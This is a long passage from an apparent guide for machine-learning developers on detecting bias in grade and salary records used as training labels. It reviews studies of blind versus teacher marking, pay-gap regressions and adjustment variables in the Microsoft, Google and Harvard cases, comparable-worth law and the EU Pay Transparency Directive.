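Otten assumes that the gap between girls and boys would be the same in grades and test scores if teachers graded everyone alike. He argues that this is plausible because the test follows the national curriculum. But German grades also include oral participation, and teachers may reward effort and good behaviour, which the test does not measure. If girls do their homework more reliably, they could earn higher grades even from an unprejudiced teacher. Otten says his data can't fully separate this explanation from prejudice.

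In maths, the grading term is 0.455 among teachers with less than two years of experience and 0.239 among the rest. This hints that the term reflects more than what students do, since otherwise it shouldn't depend so much on who is marking. However, new teachers may have different classes or give more weight to homework. The difference is also smaller and less certain in German (0.359 against 0.250), and Otten could not distinguish it from chance in English and the three sciences.

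The national test may also be less accurate than teachers' grades. Andersland raises the possibility that girls do better on classroom tests than on national exams. If nerves or an unfamiliar format lower girls' scores on the national test, teachers' grades could be a better measure of what the girls know.

Whether credit for effort counts as label bias depends on the standard the developer has chosen. If a grade is supposed to measure mastery alone, this credit is label bias whenever one group receives more of it, even if the teacher means well. If the school intends its grades to include effort, the credit belongs in the grade, and replacing grades with test scores would remove something the school wanted to measure.

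### How noise in a test can look like prejudice

Researchers often use a different calculation to check whether teachers give the same judgement to students with the same test score. This method can show bias where there is none, although it seems more direct than comparing averages.

Suppose students from richer families average 80 on a test and students from poorer families average 70. The test has a reliability of 0.9, meaning that nine-tenths of the variation in scores within each group reflects real ability and the rest is luck. One student from each group scores 75. The richer student scored below her group's average, so bad luck probably played some part, and the best estimate of her ability is 80 − 0.9 × 5 = 75.5. For the poorer student, good luck is more likely, and the best estimate is 70 + 0.9 × 5 = 74.5. A teacher who has seen a year of both students' work and judges it perfectly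 will, on average, rate the richer student one point higher. A researcher who has only the test scores to compare with the teacher's ratings would count that point as prejudice.

This is the objection that van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, raise against much of the research on teacher bias. In words, their formula is:

measured gap = real gap + (effect of ability on the teacher's judgement × difference in ability between groups × (1 − reliability))

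In the Netherlands, primary school teachers recommend a secondary school track for each child at about age twelve. Like grades, these recommendations are teachers' judgements, and secondary schools generally can't place a child above the recommended track. Among 148,019 children, those whose parents earned one standard deviation more were 2.8 percentage points more likely to be recommended for a track leading to higher education, even with the same test score. A similar finding by the Dutch school inspectorate in 2016 contributed to a national reform that reduced teachers' role in placing children.

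Van Huizen and colleagues estimated the test's reliability by checking how well children's scores from earlier in the school year predicted their later scores. This gave a reliability of 0.88, close to what the makers of well-known admissions tests report. After correction for noise, one extra unit on the test scale raised the chance of a higher-track recommendation by 0.433, and one standard deviation of parental income was associated with a test score 0.229 units higher. The error is therefore 0.433 × 0.229 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.012, or 1.2 of the 2.8 percentage points.

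Across three methods of correction, noise in the test accounted for 35 to 43 percent of the gap, a large share for a test that is reliable by normal standards. The rest of the gap isn't all prejudice either, because Dutch teachers are supposed to consider motivation and classroom behaviour as well as test results.

The error grows with the difference in ability between the groups and with the noise in the test. It always makes teachers look harsher towards the lower-scoring group than they are. A short quiz would therefore be a poor blind measure for this calculation, even if its questions were fair.

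### Minority students in Germany

In *Discrimination in Grading?*, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2024) applied the difference-in-differences equation to German fourth- and ninth-graders. They found that teachers marked ethnic minority students up relative to the blind test, not down as many people would expect. They counted students as a minority if they, or at least one parent, were born abroad. On the blind test, these students were 0.615 SD behind in German and 0.462 SD behind in maths. In teachers' grades, the gaps were 0.356 and 0.259 SD.

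One explanation is that the test underrates students who struggle with its language. Bredtmann and colleagues checked this by looking only at students who always spoke German at home. The gap still shrank, though by less. It also shrank in English, where weak German shouldn't affect the test score. Another explanation is that teachers make allowances for disadvantaged students. In German lessons the gap shrank by 0.32 SD among teachers who said they demanded less of weaker students, and by 0.18 SD among those who did not. Students from poor families without a migration background also did better in grades than on the test, relative to other students.

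Bredtmann and colleagues argue that their equation avoids the problem of noise in test scores. Random errors in a test do average out when a researcher compares the means of large groups, but converting grades and scores to standard deviations brings part of the problem back. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by 6 points and the standard deviation of all scores is 10, so the gap is 0.6 SD. Teachers' grades have the same 6-point gap, but they also vary for reasons unrelated to the test or group membership, which raises their standard deviation to 14. The gap in grades is therefore 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43 SD, which is 0.17 SD smaller than the gap in scores even though the teachers favoured nobody.

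The paper's other calculation suggests that this matters. Among students in the same class with the same test score and similar family backgrounds, minority students' grades were only 0.03 SD higher in German and 0.05 SD higher in maths. Those figures are probably too low, because noise in the test makes teachers look harsher towards the lower-scoring group. These results show no sign of teachers marking minority students down, but the evidence for favouritism is much weaker than the 0.26 SD reduction in German suggests.

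Noise of this kind can shrink a gap but not reverse it, so it can't explain why German girls score lower than boys on the maths test but get higher maths grades.

Results vary elsewhere. Bredtmann and colleagues cite studies that found teachers biased against minority students, and research in England in which teachers' grades favoured some ethnic groups and disadvantaged others. A developer therefore can't assume that grades from different countries are biased in the same direction.

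### Marking the same script twice

If two people mark the same exam script and only one knows who wrote it, their marks can't differ because the test and the grade measured different skills. Nerves on the day can't explain a difference either, and nor can homework, unless the student's own teacher lets it influence the exam mark.

In *Are Boys Discriminated in Swedish High Schools?* (2011), Hinnerich, Höglin and Johannesson compared blind and ordinary marks for exams in Swedish. They found no gender bias, as Otten reports in his review of earlier work.

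Andersland could make both kinds of comparison in Norway. In 2015 the city of Bergen had final-year tests in its lower secondary schools marked twice, once by the student's own teacher and once by a second teacher who did not know the student's name. Andersland also had the same kind of data as Otten, with teachers' course grades and results from a separate national exam. Norwegian rules forbid teachers to count behaviour in these grades, and he chose maths and written Norwegian because neither has an oral component.

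He found that the gap between boys and girls differed significantly between course grades and the separate exam. When he compared two marks for the same script, the difference was similar in size but no longer statistically significant, which leaves open whether teachers were biased. The second markers also worked at the students' own schools, and the teachers probably knew about the experiment, so they may have marked more carefully than usual.

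Andersland also found that teachers' marks and blind marks responded differently to ability, even on the same script. For example, a teacher who knows her class might avoid extreme marks and move every script a fifth of the way towards 65. If blind markers give group A an average of 70 and group B an average of 60, her averages will be 69 and 61. The gap falls from 10 points to 8, so she appears to favour group B by 2 points, although she applied the same rule to everybody. To detect this, a developer can compare the two marks separately for weak, average and strong scripts. If teachers raise the marks of weak scripts equally in both groups, the apparent bias comes from how they use the scale.

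Double marking also needs a fairly large sample. Suppose the difference between a script's two marks has a standard deviation of 8 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point bias at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a developer needs about 250 double-marked scripts from each group. Detecting a 1-point bias takes about 1,000 per group.

### Changing only the name

A paired test removes the student's real history. David Quinn describes one in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He showed 1,549 American teachers a short piece of writing about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. Each teacher read one of two randomly assigned versions, identical except that the boy's brother was called Dashawn in one, to suggest a Black author, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one.

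The teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level, with no further guidance. About 35 percent rated the Connor version at grade level or higher, compared with about 30 percent for the Dashawn version, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The teachers then rated the writing again using a rubric that described what each of four levels required, from failing to recount an event to giving a well-elaborated account of one. The gap disappeared, with about 37 percent of teachers putting each version in the top two levels.

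The gap is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. If half the teachers saw each version, the margin of error is about 4.7 points in either direction.

The evidence that the rubric removed the bias is weaker. Every teacher used the rubric second, after rating the same text. The rubric also had four levels instead of seven and covered only how well the boy recounted an event. Any of these differences might have reduced the gap. Quinn acknowledges the difference in scale length and notes that the teachers weren't marking students they knew. They also had no time pressure and only one text to mark.

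Quinn also measured the teachers' racial attitudes by asking them directly and by giving them a timed word-sorting test. Neither measure predicted which teachers rated the Dashawn version lower. A school therefore shouldn't expect an attitude test to identify its biased markers.

### A university that stopped showing names

In autumn 2009 Stockholm University made its standard written exams anonymous. Theses, presentations and lab work still carried names, so they show what happened to grades over the same years without the reform. Jansson and Tyrefors (2025), in *The effect of an anonymous grading reform*, compared the two kinds of work using 1.83 million grades from 2005 to 2013. In the simplest version of their analysis, women's lead over men changed as follows:

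| Women's lead (SD) | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exams | 0.133 | 0.127 | −0.006 |
| Other work | 0.110 | 0.064 | −0.046 |

The effect of the reform is the difference between the two changes, −0.006 − (−0.046) = 0.040 SD in women's favour. After adjusting for factors such as age and study programme, Jansson and Tyrefors settled on an estimate of about 0.035 SD.

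Women's lead on written exams stayed almost the same while their lead on other work fell. The estimate assumes that, without the reform, their lead on exams would have fallen equally. To support this assumption, Jansson and Tyrefors show that the difference in women's lead between the two kinds of work was stable in the years before 2009 and changed only afterwards. Two earlier studies, each using part of the university's data, had reached conflicting conclusions about the reform.

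The whole effect came from courses with fewer than 100 participants, where it was 0.060 SD. This fits the idea that bias depends on knowing the student, since a name may mean little to the marker in a large lecture course. Women also gained in departments where most teachers were men. The estimate had the opposite sign in departments where most teachers were women, but it was too uncertain to rely on.

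*The Genius is a Male*, by Jansson and Tyrefors, looked at economics exams at the same university, where graders were randomly assigned to questions. Before anonymous marking, both male and female graders favoured male students, and male graders did so more. The bias towards students of the grader's own sex disappeared once the exams were anonymous.

Letting markers see students' names seems to have disadvantaged women in Stockholm, while German school grades favour girls relative to blind tests. These results don't contradict each other, because the German grades include a term of classroom participation, whereas the Swedish reform changed only whether markers could see who had written an exam. University teachers in Stockholm may also hold different stereotypes from German schoolteachers.

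### The order of the pile

Some unfairness in marking is unrelated to the marker's opinion of the student. Canvas, a widely used program for handing in and marking coursework, shows submissions to markers in alphabetical order of surname unless they change the setting. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied how this order affected grades at a large American university between 2014 and 2022.

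Scores fell as markers worked through the pile. Submissions that a marker reached after the first fifty scored about 0.2 SD lower than the first ten, after adjustment for the students' earlier grades and other characteristics. Students with surnames late in the alphabet might have been weaker, so Pei and colleagues also looked at markers who had worked in a roughly random order, and found a larger drop of 0.26 SD. Students whose work came late in the pile were also more likely to ask for a new mark than others with the same score, which suggests that the marking got worse and not just stricter.

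Under alphabetical marking, students with surnames from A to E scored 0.016 SD higher than under random order, and those from U to Z scored 0.017 SD lower. *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (UMSI News, 2024), from the University of Michigan's School of Information, reports a gap of 0.6 points out of 100 between early and late surnames. This gap is much smaller than the drop in grades from the start to the end of a pile, because many piles are short and markers don't always reach the late surnames last. About 5 percent of markers worked from Z to A, and among them students with late surnames had the advantage. That reversal is good evidence that the order caused the gap, because a real difference in ability would not reverse with the marking order.

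Because the default order is alphabetical, a tired marker's harshness falls on the same students in every course, rather than averaging out as it would in a random order. The alphabetical order can also affect ethnic groups unequally. Asian students accounted for 31 percent of the submissions from students with surnames from U to Z, but only 14 percent of those from A to E. The resulting difference between ethnic groups would be tiny, but it would exist even if no marker were prejudiced.

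Hiding the names would not solve this problem if the software kept the submissions in alphabetical order. Pei and colleagues propose shuffling them, which is free. For old records, if the system saved the time of each mark, a developer can reconstruct the order and estimate how much scores fell as grading went on.

### What a developer may conclude

The designs support different conclusions about a set of grades:

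| Design | What a gap supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' grades against a separate blind test | The grades and the test rank the groups differently | Whether the cause is bias, effort or the test itself |
| Same script, one marker blind | Knowing the student changed the marks for this kind of work | Whether teachers favour a group or use the scale differently |
| Random names on one script | The name itself influenced these markers | How far any real student's grade is wrong |
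| Switch to anonymous marking | Seeing names affected marks at this institution | Whether other changes at the time contributed |
| Records of marking order | The marking process moved scores | Why markers became harsher |

For a developer deciding whether to train on a particular mark book, the most useful of these tests is usually to have a sample of its scripts marked again without names. This tests the actual labels, while Quinn's experiment can only give a reason to suspect them. It also allows the developer to estimate the size of the bias. If blind marking narrows the gap between two groups by 3 points on average, and by a similar amount for weak and strong scripts, 3 points is a reasonable first estimate of the label bias on those essays. The estimate doesn't carry over to participation marks, because nobody can mark participation blind.

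Comparing grades with a separate test takes less work when test scores already exist, and it covers the whole grade, including participation. But the 0.238 SD gap in German maths grades doesn't justify adding that amount to every boy's grade. The developer would first need to know how much of the gap was credit for effort, and whether the grade was meant to include effort.

If the scripts no longer exist and the students sat no common test, none of these comparisons can check the old grades. England came close to this position in 2020, when the government cancelled the summer exams. An essay-marking program trained on the same teachers' marks can't provide the missing check.

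## Testing salary records and choosing what to adjust for

A second teacher can check a grade by marking the essay without knowing who wrote it, but salaries have no equivalent check. Analysts who want to test a payroll file therefore compare people who are similar on paper to see whether the firm pays men and women, or members of different ethnic groups, alike. The result depends on which factors the analyst holds constant, such as job level or years of experience. These factors are called adjustment variables. Adjusting for a badly chosen variable can hide bias, and leaving out a relevant one can make a fair employer look biased.

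### How a pay regression works

Suppose a firm pays every junior 60,000 and every senior 90,000. It employs 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are senior.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors, at 90,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Juniors, at 60,000 | 50 | 70 |
| Average salary | 75,000 | 69,000 |

A pay regression finds the equation that best fits all the salaries at once. With job level as the only adjustment variable, the equation is:

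salary = α + β × woman + γ × senior + error

"Woman" and "senior" are each 1 or 0, as "girl" and "teacher" were in the grading equation. If the analyst leaves out the senior term, the best fit has α = 75,000 and β = −6,000, where β is the difference between women's and men's average salaries. With the senior term, α is 60,000 and γ is 30,000, and β is 0 because men and women at the same level earn the same.

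In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a way to split such a gap into two parts. When base pay is the same for both groups, as it is here, the split is:

explained part = what seniority adds to a man's pay × (share of men who are senior − share of women who are senior)

unexplained part = share of women who are senior × (what seniority adds to a man's pay − what it adds to a woman's)

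In this firm, the explained part is 30,000 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 6,000 and the unexplained part is 0. If the firm paid senior women 85,000, women's average would fall to 67,500 and the gap would grow to 7,500. At the men's rate of 30,000, the explained part would still be 6,000, and the remaining 0.3 × 5,000 = 1,500 would be unexplained. But an analyst could just as reasonably value the difference in seniority at the women's rate of 25,000, which makes 5,000 explained and 2,500 unexplained. A published "unexplained gap" is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst says whose pay rate was used.

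The "explained" part of the gap is only the part that goes along with a recorded difference between the groups, whether or not that difference is fair. The unexplained part may come from discrimination or from something the file lacks or records badly. For example, many payroll files have no work history, so analysts estimate experience from age. That overstates the experience of anyone who spent years at home with children, which more women than men do. Women then look underpaid in the regression for experience they don't have, much as a noisy test made Dutch teachers look more prejudiced than they were.

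### When the employer decides the adjustment variable

Whether β = 0 clears the invented firm depends on how it chose its seniors. If the women were as well qualified as the men and managers passed them over, a fair process would have made half of them senior too. Their average would then be 75,000, so the whole 6,000 is bias. If a fair process would have made 40 percent of the women senior, 3,000 is bias. Assuming that the men deserved their promotions, the rule is:

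bias = 30,000 × (share of women a fair process would have made senior − 0.30)

The payroll records show that 30 percent of the women are seniors, but not what share of the women have the skills a senior needs. A regression that adjusts for level gives β = 0 whatever that share is. Leaving level out can also mislead, because if only 30 percent of the women had those skills, the unadjusted gap of 6,000 would make a fair firm look biased.

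A lawsuit against Microsoft shows how much this choice can matter in a real payroll. Three women alleged that the company underpaid and under-promoted women in technical jobs, and the Princeton economist Henry Farber analysed its records from 2010 to 2016 for them. Robart (2018), in *Moussouris v. Microsoft Corp*, a federal judge's ruling on which experts the court would hear, gives his results:

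| Held constant | How much less women earned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.6% |
| Experience, age, year and location | 7.4% |
| Also performance review and type of work | 6.3% |
| Also job title | 2.8% |

Job title alone removes more than half of the remaining gap. Farber called job title and level "tainted variables", meaning that they depend partly on the employer's own, possibly discriminatory, decisions. He also left out "stock level", a pay band, because adjusting for it would mean comparing women with men who earn about the same. He did include performance reviews, which are also managers' judgements, so even the 6.3 percent may be too low.

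A claim that a variable is tainted needs evidence. Farber tested the stock levels by making them the outcome of a regression instead of adjusting for them. Women were 2.1 percentage points less likely than comparable men to advance from one level to the next, a shortfall of 518 advancements. Microsoft's expert, Ali Saad, also found a statistically significant 2.21 percent shortfall in women's promotions in engineering. In IT operations, he found a small surplus that could have been due to chance.

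Adjusting for more factors can leave fewer people to compare. Saad compared only people who matched on many factors at once, which divided the engineers into nearly 59,000 pools. Of these pools, 39 percent had only one person and almost 70 percent had only men or only women, so they allowed no comparison between men and women.

Robart allowed Farber's evidence because he found the method sound enough for a court to hear. He did not decide whether Microsoft had put women at too low a level. The women were later unable to bring their claims as a class action and lost an appeal on that point (BNN Bloomberg, 2021), so their claims were never tried as a class.

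### The American pay gap with more and more held constant

The same pattern appears in national figures. In *The Gender Wage Gap*, the standard US account, Blau and Kahn (2017) used a long-running survey of American families to compare the hourly pay of men and women who worked full-time.

| Held constant | Gap in 1980 | Gap in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.9% | 20.7% |
| Education, experience, race and region | 28.9% | 17.9% |
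| Also occupation, industry and union membership | 20.6% | 8.4% |

By 2010 education explained none of the pay gap, since women had slightly more education than men. Occupation accounted for about a third of the gap and industry for nearly a fifth. Blau and Kahn also found that the gap had narrowed much more slowly among the highest earners than among middle or low earners.

The unadjusted gap widened from 2023 to 2024. Among people who worked full-time all year, the typical woman earned 82.7 percent as much as the typical man in 2023 and 80.9 percent in 2024, according to the Census Bureau. These figures compare median annual earnings, so they don't directly continue the series in the table.

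Neither the 20.7 percent figure nor the 8.4 percent figure measures the amount of discrimination, although newspaper writers often argue over which one does. The larger figure includes differences in experience that an employer may reasonably pay for. The smaller one is adjusted for occupation, which can hide discrimination, since employers decide whom to hire into well-paid occupations and some occupations may pay badly because women do them.

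Developers often make the same assumption when they sort their features. In *Impacts of Social Factors in Wage Definitions*, Quadros, Magalhães and colleagues (2023) trained models on Brazilian employment records. They divided the features into "social" ones, such as race and gender, that ideally should not affect pay, and "objective" ones, such as occupation and education, that should. They acknowledge that prejudice can influence which jobs people of each race get, which would mean that occupation reflects prejudice too.

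### Google's pay review

Google's *Ensuring we pay fairly and equitably* reported in 2019 that the company's annual pay review had found men earning less than women for similar work. Each year an algorithm proposes every employee's pay based on the job's market rate, location and level and the employee's performance rating. Managers may change the amount if they give a reason. Before the new pay takes effect, analysts run a separate regression for each job group (one type of job at one level). According to Google, they adjust for factors such as tenure, location and performance rating, and they skip job groups with fewer than 30 people or fewer than five from any group they are comparing.

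The review covered 91 percent of staff, and Google paid $9.7 million to 10,677 people, or about $900 each. Level 4 software engineers, a very large group, needed adjustments because managers had given men less discretionary money than women. Almost half of the $9.7 million corrected differences in offers to new employees, which Google had not checked in earlier years.

Such a review can detect smaller pay gaps in larger groups. Suppose salaries typically differ by 10 percent from what the regression predicts. In a group of 600 men and 300 women, a gap of about 1.4 percent is enough to be statistically significant. In a group of 25 men and five women, the gap has to reach nearly 10 percent. A company that tests each group separately can therefore correct a small difference among its software engineers and miss a much larger one in a small team.

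The main objection was that Google had adjusted for job level without checking whether it assigned levels fairly. Bend Bulletin's *Google discovers that company wage gap favors women* (2019), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the claims of Kelly Ellis, a former engineer who was suing the company. She said that Google hired her at Level 3, the level for recent graduates, although she had four years of experience, and within weeks hired a man who had graduated in the same year for the same team at Level 4. Comparing the pay of Level 3 women with that of Level 3 men would miss such a difference. Google denied underpaying women but agreed that levelling, ratings and promotion also affect pay, and said it would review them.

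Unfair levelling can even make women look overpaid. Suppose 20 of the 70 junior women in the invented firm deserved to be senior, and their managers partly made up for it by paying them 63,000 instead of 60,000. Junior women would then average about 60,860 and junior men 60,000. If the firm adjusted for level, it would conclude that the junior men were underpaid and give them raises, although each of the 20 women would still be paid 27,000 less than she should be. Google's published figures don't show whether this happened there.

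The lawsuit produced estimates of how much job levels affect the pay gap. UC Irvine's *Women at Google miss out on thousands of dollars* (2020) summarizes an analysis by the economist David Neumark for the women who sued. He found that women earned about $2,000 a year less than men on paper, but might be losing $17,000 because of discriminatory job classifications. UC Irvine's *Google women seek class-action status for gender-pay lawsuit* (2020) gives the larger figure as how much less women earned than "the similarly-situated man". The two sides disagreed about whether a man at a higher level is similarly situated.

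Google settled for $118 million, and the court gave final approval in October 2022, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ellis v. Google*. In *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, the women's lawyers, Finberg, Cervantez and colleagues (2022), attributed about 40 percent of the possible damages to unequal pay within the same job code and about 60 percent to levelling. The share for levelling ranged from 43 to 81 percent depending on the statistical model, and Google disputed that it owed any damages. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the levels were biased. Google agreed to pay for two outside experts, an organizational psychologist to examine how it sets levels for new employees and a labour economist to examine the pay review.

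### The dispute over Harvard's personal rating

The most thorough public argument about an adjustment variable was between two economists and concerned college admissions rather than pay. Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. Peter Arcidiacono analysed the admissions records for the group, and David Card analysed them for Harvard.

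Harvard's admissions officers rate each applicant's academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities. The personal rating covers traits such as likeability, courage and kindness, and Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings on average than white applicants. An analyst has to adjust for the rating if it measures real differences that Harvard values, but if officers rated Asian Americans lower because of their race, adjusting for it leaves part of the discrimination out of the estimate.

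Arcidiacono left the personal rating out of his model. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) sets out his argument using records made public in the Harvard case. Among 142,728 applicants who were not recruited athletes or children of alumni, donors or staff, Harvard admitted 5.13 percent of Asian Americans and 4.89 percent of white applicants. But the Asian American applicants had stronger academic records, and they were about 1 percentage point less likely to get in than similar white applicants. Removing that penalty would raise their chances by 19 percent. Adding the rating to the model shrinks the penalty, but by less than half.

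Card objected that leaving out a factor Harvard considers produces omitted-variable bias, in which the regression attributes that factor's effect to race. In *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D* (Card, 2018), he pointed out that officers based the personal rating partly on essays and recommendation letters, whose full text was not in the data, so an unexplained gap might reflect what the officers had read. He also accused Arcidiacono of inconsistency. The same kind of regression showed unexplained gaps in favour of Asian Americans in the academic and extracurricular ratings. Arcidiacono put those gaps down to strengths missing from the data, but he attributed the gap against Asian Americans in the personal rating to bias.

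Arcidiacono and colleagues reply that researchers usually expect a group that is stronger on recorded characteristics to be stronger on unrecorded ones too. Asian Americans were stronger on the recorded characteristics that go with a high personal rating, yet they received lower personal ratings than those characteristics predicted. In the academic rating, the unexplained gap favors Asian Americans, as expected. They add that if adjusting for the accused institution's own ratings were always legitimate, any employer could discriminate freely by inventing a rating and marking the unwanted group down on it.

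That answer is persuasive about what an institution could do without being caught, but less persuasive about Harvard, because it depends on which characteristics should correlate with the personal rating. Card found that white applicants were more likely to have strong scores across the teacher, counsellor and alumni ratings, which Harvard's handbook lists among the inputs to the personal rating. But teachers and counsellors could share the officers' prejudice, and adjusting for their ratings would then hide it again.

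Eighteen economists supported Card on appeal. Their *Brief of Professors of Economics as Amici Curiae* (Akerlof, Baum and colleagues, 2020) argues that an analyst should choose the variables before seeing the results and drop an available one only for a compelling reason. It also reports that the trial judge called both approaches "econometrically defensible" and looked at Card's model with and without the rating. With the rating included, the model showed no statistically significant sign of discrimination, and in three of the six years being Asian American slightly raised an applicant's chances. Without it, the model showed a penalty well below 1 percentage point.

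The two sides' numbers differed partly because of the rating and partly because Card kept athletes and the children of alumni, donors and staff in the data. Akerlof and colleagues note that this choice alone cut Arcidiacono's estimated penalty by a quarter. Card also analysed each year separately, because applicants compete only with others in the same year.

The judge ruled for Harvard. The Supreme Court ended the college's use of race in admissions in 2023 without deciding which regression was right. More regressions on the same records probably could not have settled the question, because a prejudiced rating and a rating based on weaker letters can produce the same numbers. A better test would be to have new readers rate a sample of complete files with names and other signs of race removed, although some signs, such as an essay about a family's emigration from Korea, would be hard to disguise.

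A developer with a payroll file can at least do what the judge did and report the result both with and without adjusting for the disputed variable. If the rest of the model is sound and the variable reflects partly merit and partly prejudice, the true bias probably lies between the two results. If the results are close, the dispute hardly matters for this file. If they are far apart, as they were at Microsoft, the next step is to check who received each level or rating and whether their qualifications account for it.

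### Comparing different occupations

Adjusting for occupation means comparing only people in the same job, so it cannot reveal whether an employer underpays a whole occupation because most of the people in it are women. To test for that, an analyst needs a common scale for different jobs, such as librarian and electrician. Job evaluation provides one by giving each job points for what it demands.

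The best-known American case began with a study that Washington State commissioned in 1974. Evaluators gave each state job up to 280 points for knowledge and skills, 140 for mental demands, 160 for accountability and 20 for working conditions. Among jobs with similar points, those held mostly by women paid about 20 percent less than those held mostly by men.

The points depend on human judgement too. Suppose an office clerk scores 140, 60, 50 and 2 on the four factors, the last of which is working conditions, for a total of 252. A road worker scores 90, 40, 50 and 18, for a total of 198. If the evaluators had made working conditions worth up to 100 points instead of 20, and scaled everyone's score to match, the clerk would have 260 and the road worker 270. The road worker should then earn more, though neither job has changed. Job evaluation has the advantage that its weights are written down,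 so a union or a court can dispute them, whereas an ordinary salary doesn't show how anyone weighed skill against discomfort.

The public employees' union AFSCME sued Washington for paying less than its own study implied, and a trial court found that the state had discriminated. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in *AFSCME v. Washington* (1985). The state had set salaries by surveying what other employers paid, and the court held that following the market was not by itself intentional discrimination. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that "neither law nor logic deems the free market system a suspect enterprise". The court also held that commissioning a study did not oblige the state to adopt the results. The ruling concerned what American law forbids, so it left open whether the 20 percent was unfair. The state later settled with the union and raised pay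 in the jobs concerned.

### What market pay measures

Kennedy's opinion reflects a view that many economists share, that a salary is a price, not a judgment of anyone's worth. A city with too few electricians and plenty of librarians has to pay electricians more, however many points each job has. Setting both salaries by points could leave it with hundreds of applicants for the library and no electricians. Workers also accept lower pay for things they value, such as predictable hours, and competitors can hire good people away from an employer that underpays them.

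Hours and schedules explain some gaps. In *Why Do Women Earn Less Than Men?* (2022), Valentin Bolotnyy and Natalia Emanuel studied bus and train operators at Boston's transit authority, where a union contract gave men and women with the same seniority the same hourly rate. Women still earned 89 cents for each dollar men earned. Men worked 83 percent more overtime hours and took less unpaid leave. A model trained on those annual earnings would learn that women earn less, even though the authority didn't pay them less for the same hour.

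It is harder to say whether the operators freely chose their hours. A mother who turns down a Saturday shift because nobody else can look after her children has made a choice, but the fathers she works with have to make that choice less often. The authority's pay records may be unbiased by the standard of equal treatment at work but could still reflect an injustice by the luck egalitarian standard, although most of that injustice would lie outside the authority's control.

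Other evidence suggests that market pay reflects more than supply, hours and choice. In *Occupational Feminization and Pay* (2009), the sociologists Asaf Levanon, Paula England and Paul Allison followed American occupations through census records from 1950 to 2000. When the share of women in an occupation rose, its pay tended to fall afterwards, even after they adjusted for education. They found much less evidence that women moved into occupations whose pay was already falling. This pattern is what one would expect if employers value work less when women do it. However, a change in the work itself could also lower pay, and census records describe the work only roughly.

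The callbacks in Boston and Chicago also showed that competition had not stopped employers from treating equal applicants differently. And the market rate partly reflects earlier employers' decisions. The women who sued Google alleged that the company put them at lower levels because they had earned less in previous jobs. That practice would carry any earlier underpayment into their new salaries.

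Defenders of market pay often deny that work has any value apart from its price. If they are right, a market salary is always an accurate measure of what the work was worth, and a developer who agrees has no reason to use job evaluation. But an employer who accepts that women in the same job deserve the same pay, even if they would settle for less, has already rejected the idea that any pay workers will accept is fair.

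### Work of equal value in European law

Unlike the American appeals court, European Union law requires equal pay for work of equal value, even between different occupations. Under the EU Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, employers must judge equal value by skills, effort, responsibility, working conditions and any other factor relevant to the job. They must not undervalue soft skills, such as calming a distressed patient, which job evaluations have often overlooked in work done mostly by women.

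Market conditions can still justify a difference in pay. In *Enderby* (1993), a case about a British speech therapist whose employer paid pharmacists more, the European Court of Justice accepted that a shortage of candidates can justify higher pay. But the shortage justifies only the part of the difference it accounts for, so an employer who cites the market has to show how large that part is.

The directive also sets a threshold for action. Employers have to report the gap between men's and women's average pay within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. They must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three things are true of any category:

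- The gap is at least 5 percent.
- The employer has not justified it by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
- The employer has not corrected it within six months of reporting it.

At the invented firm, the result depends on how the categories are defined. The overall gap is 6,000 ÷ 75,000 = 8 percent, but if juniors and seniors are separate categories, the gap in each is zero, which is below the threshold. If their work is of equal value, they belong in one category, and the 8 percent gap exceeds the threshold. Applying the directive therefore still requires an answer to the question that Google's critics raised. Workers' representatives do have grounds to challenge the employer's answer, because the employer has to define the categories by the criteria in the law and not simply by its own job titles.

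EU countries had until June 7, 2026 to write these rules into national law. Poland brought in rules on what employers must tell job applicants in December 2025, ahead of the rest of its legislation. The Dutch government announced in 2025 that it would miss the deadline and aim for January 2027. Under the directive, the first reports from employers with at least 150 workers are due in June 2027, and those with 100 to 149 workers have until 2031. A developer who receives a European payroll file in late 2026 may therefore have to group the jobs by value herself before testing it.

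## Choosing what the model should predict

A developer who finds bias in grade or salary records can still train a model to predict those past decisions. She can instead predict a later outcome for the same people, or measure something closer to what the grade or salary was meant to reflect.

| Purpose of the model | Past decision | Later outcome | Closer to the construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking essays | The teacher's mark | Results in the next history course | The average of several blind marks |
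| Choosing students | Whether selectors accepted the applicant | Grades at college | Score on an anonymous entrance exam |
| Setting pay | The salary the firm paid | Performance reviews | Job evaluation points |

The past decision is usually the cheapest label, because every application or payslip already has one.

### Copying the selectors at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wanted to spend less time reading application forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their forms alone and offered places to about 70 percent of those it interviewed, so it decided most cases at the first reading. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms, and wrote a program to imitate them. He hoped it would also be more consistent than they were.

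He wrote the rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in today's sense. But he judged them by how closely they reproduced past decisions, as a developer judges a model of such decisions. He adjusted the program until, in 1979, its gradings had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

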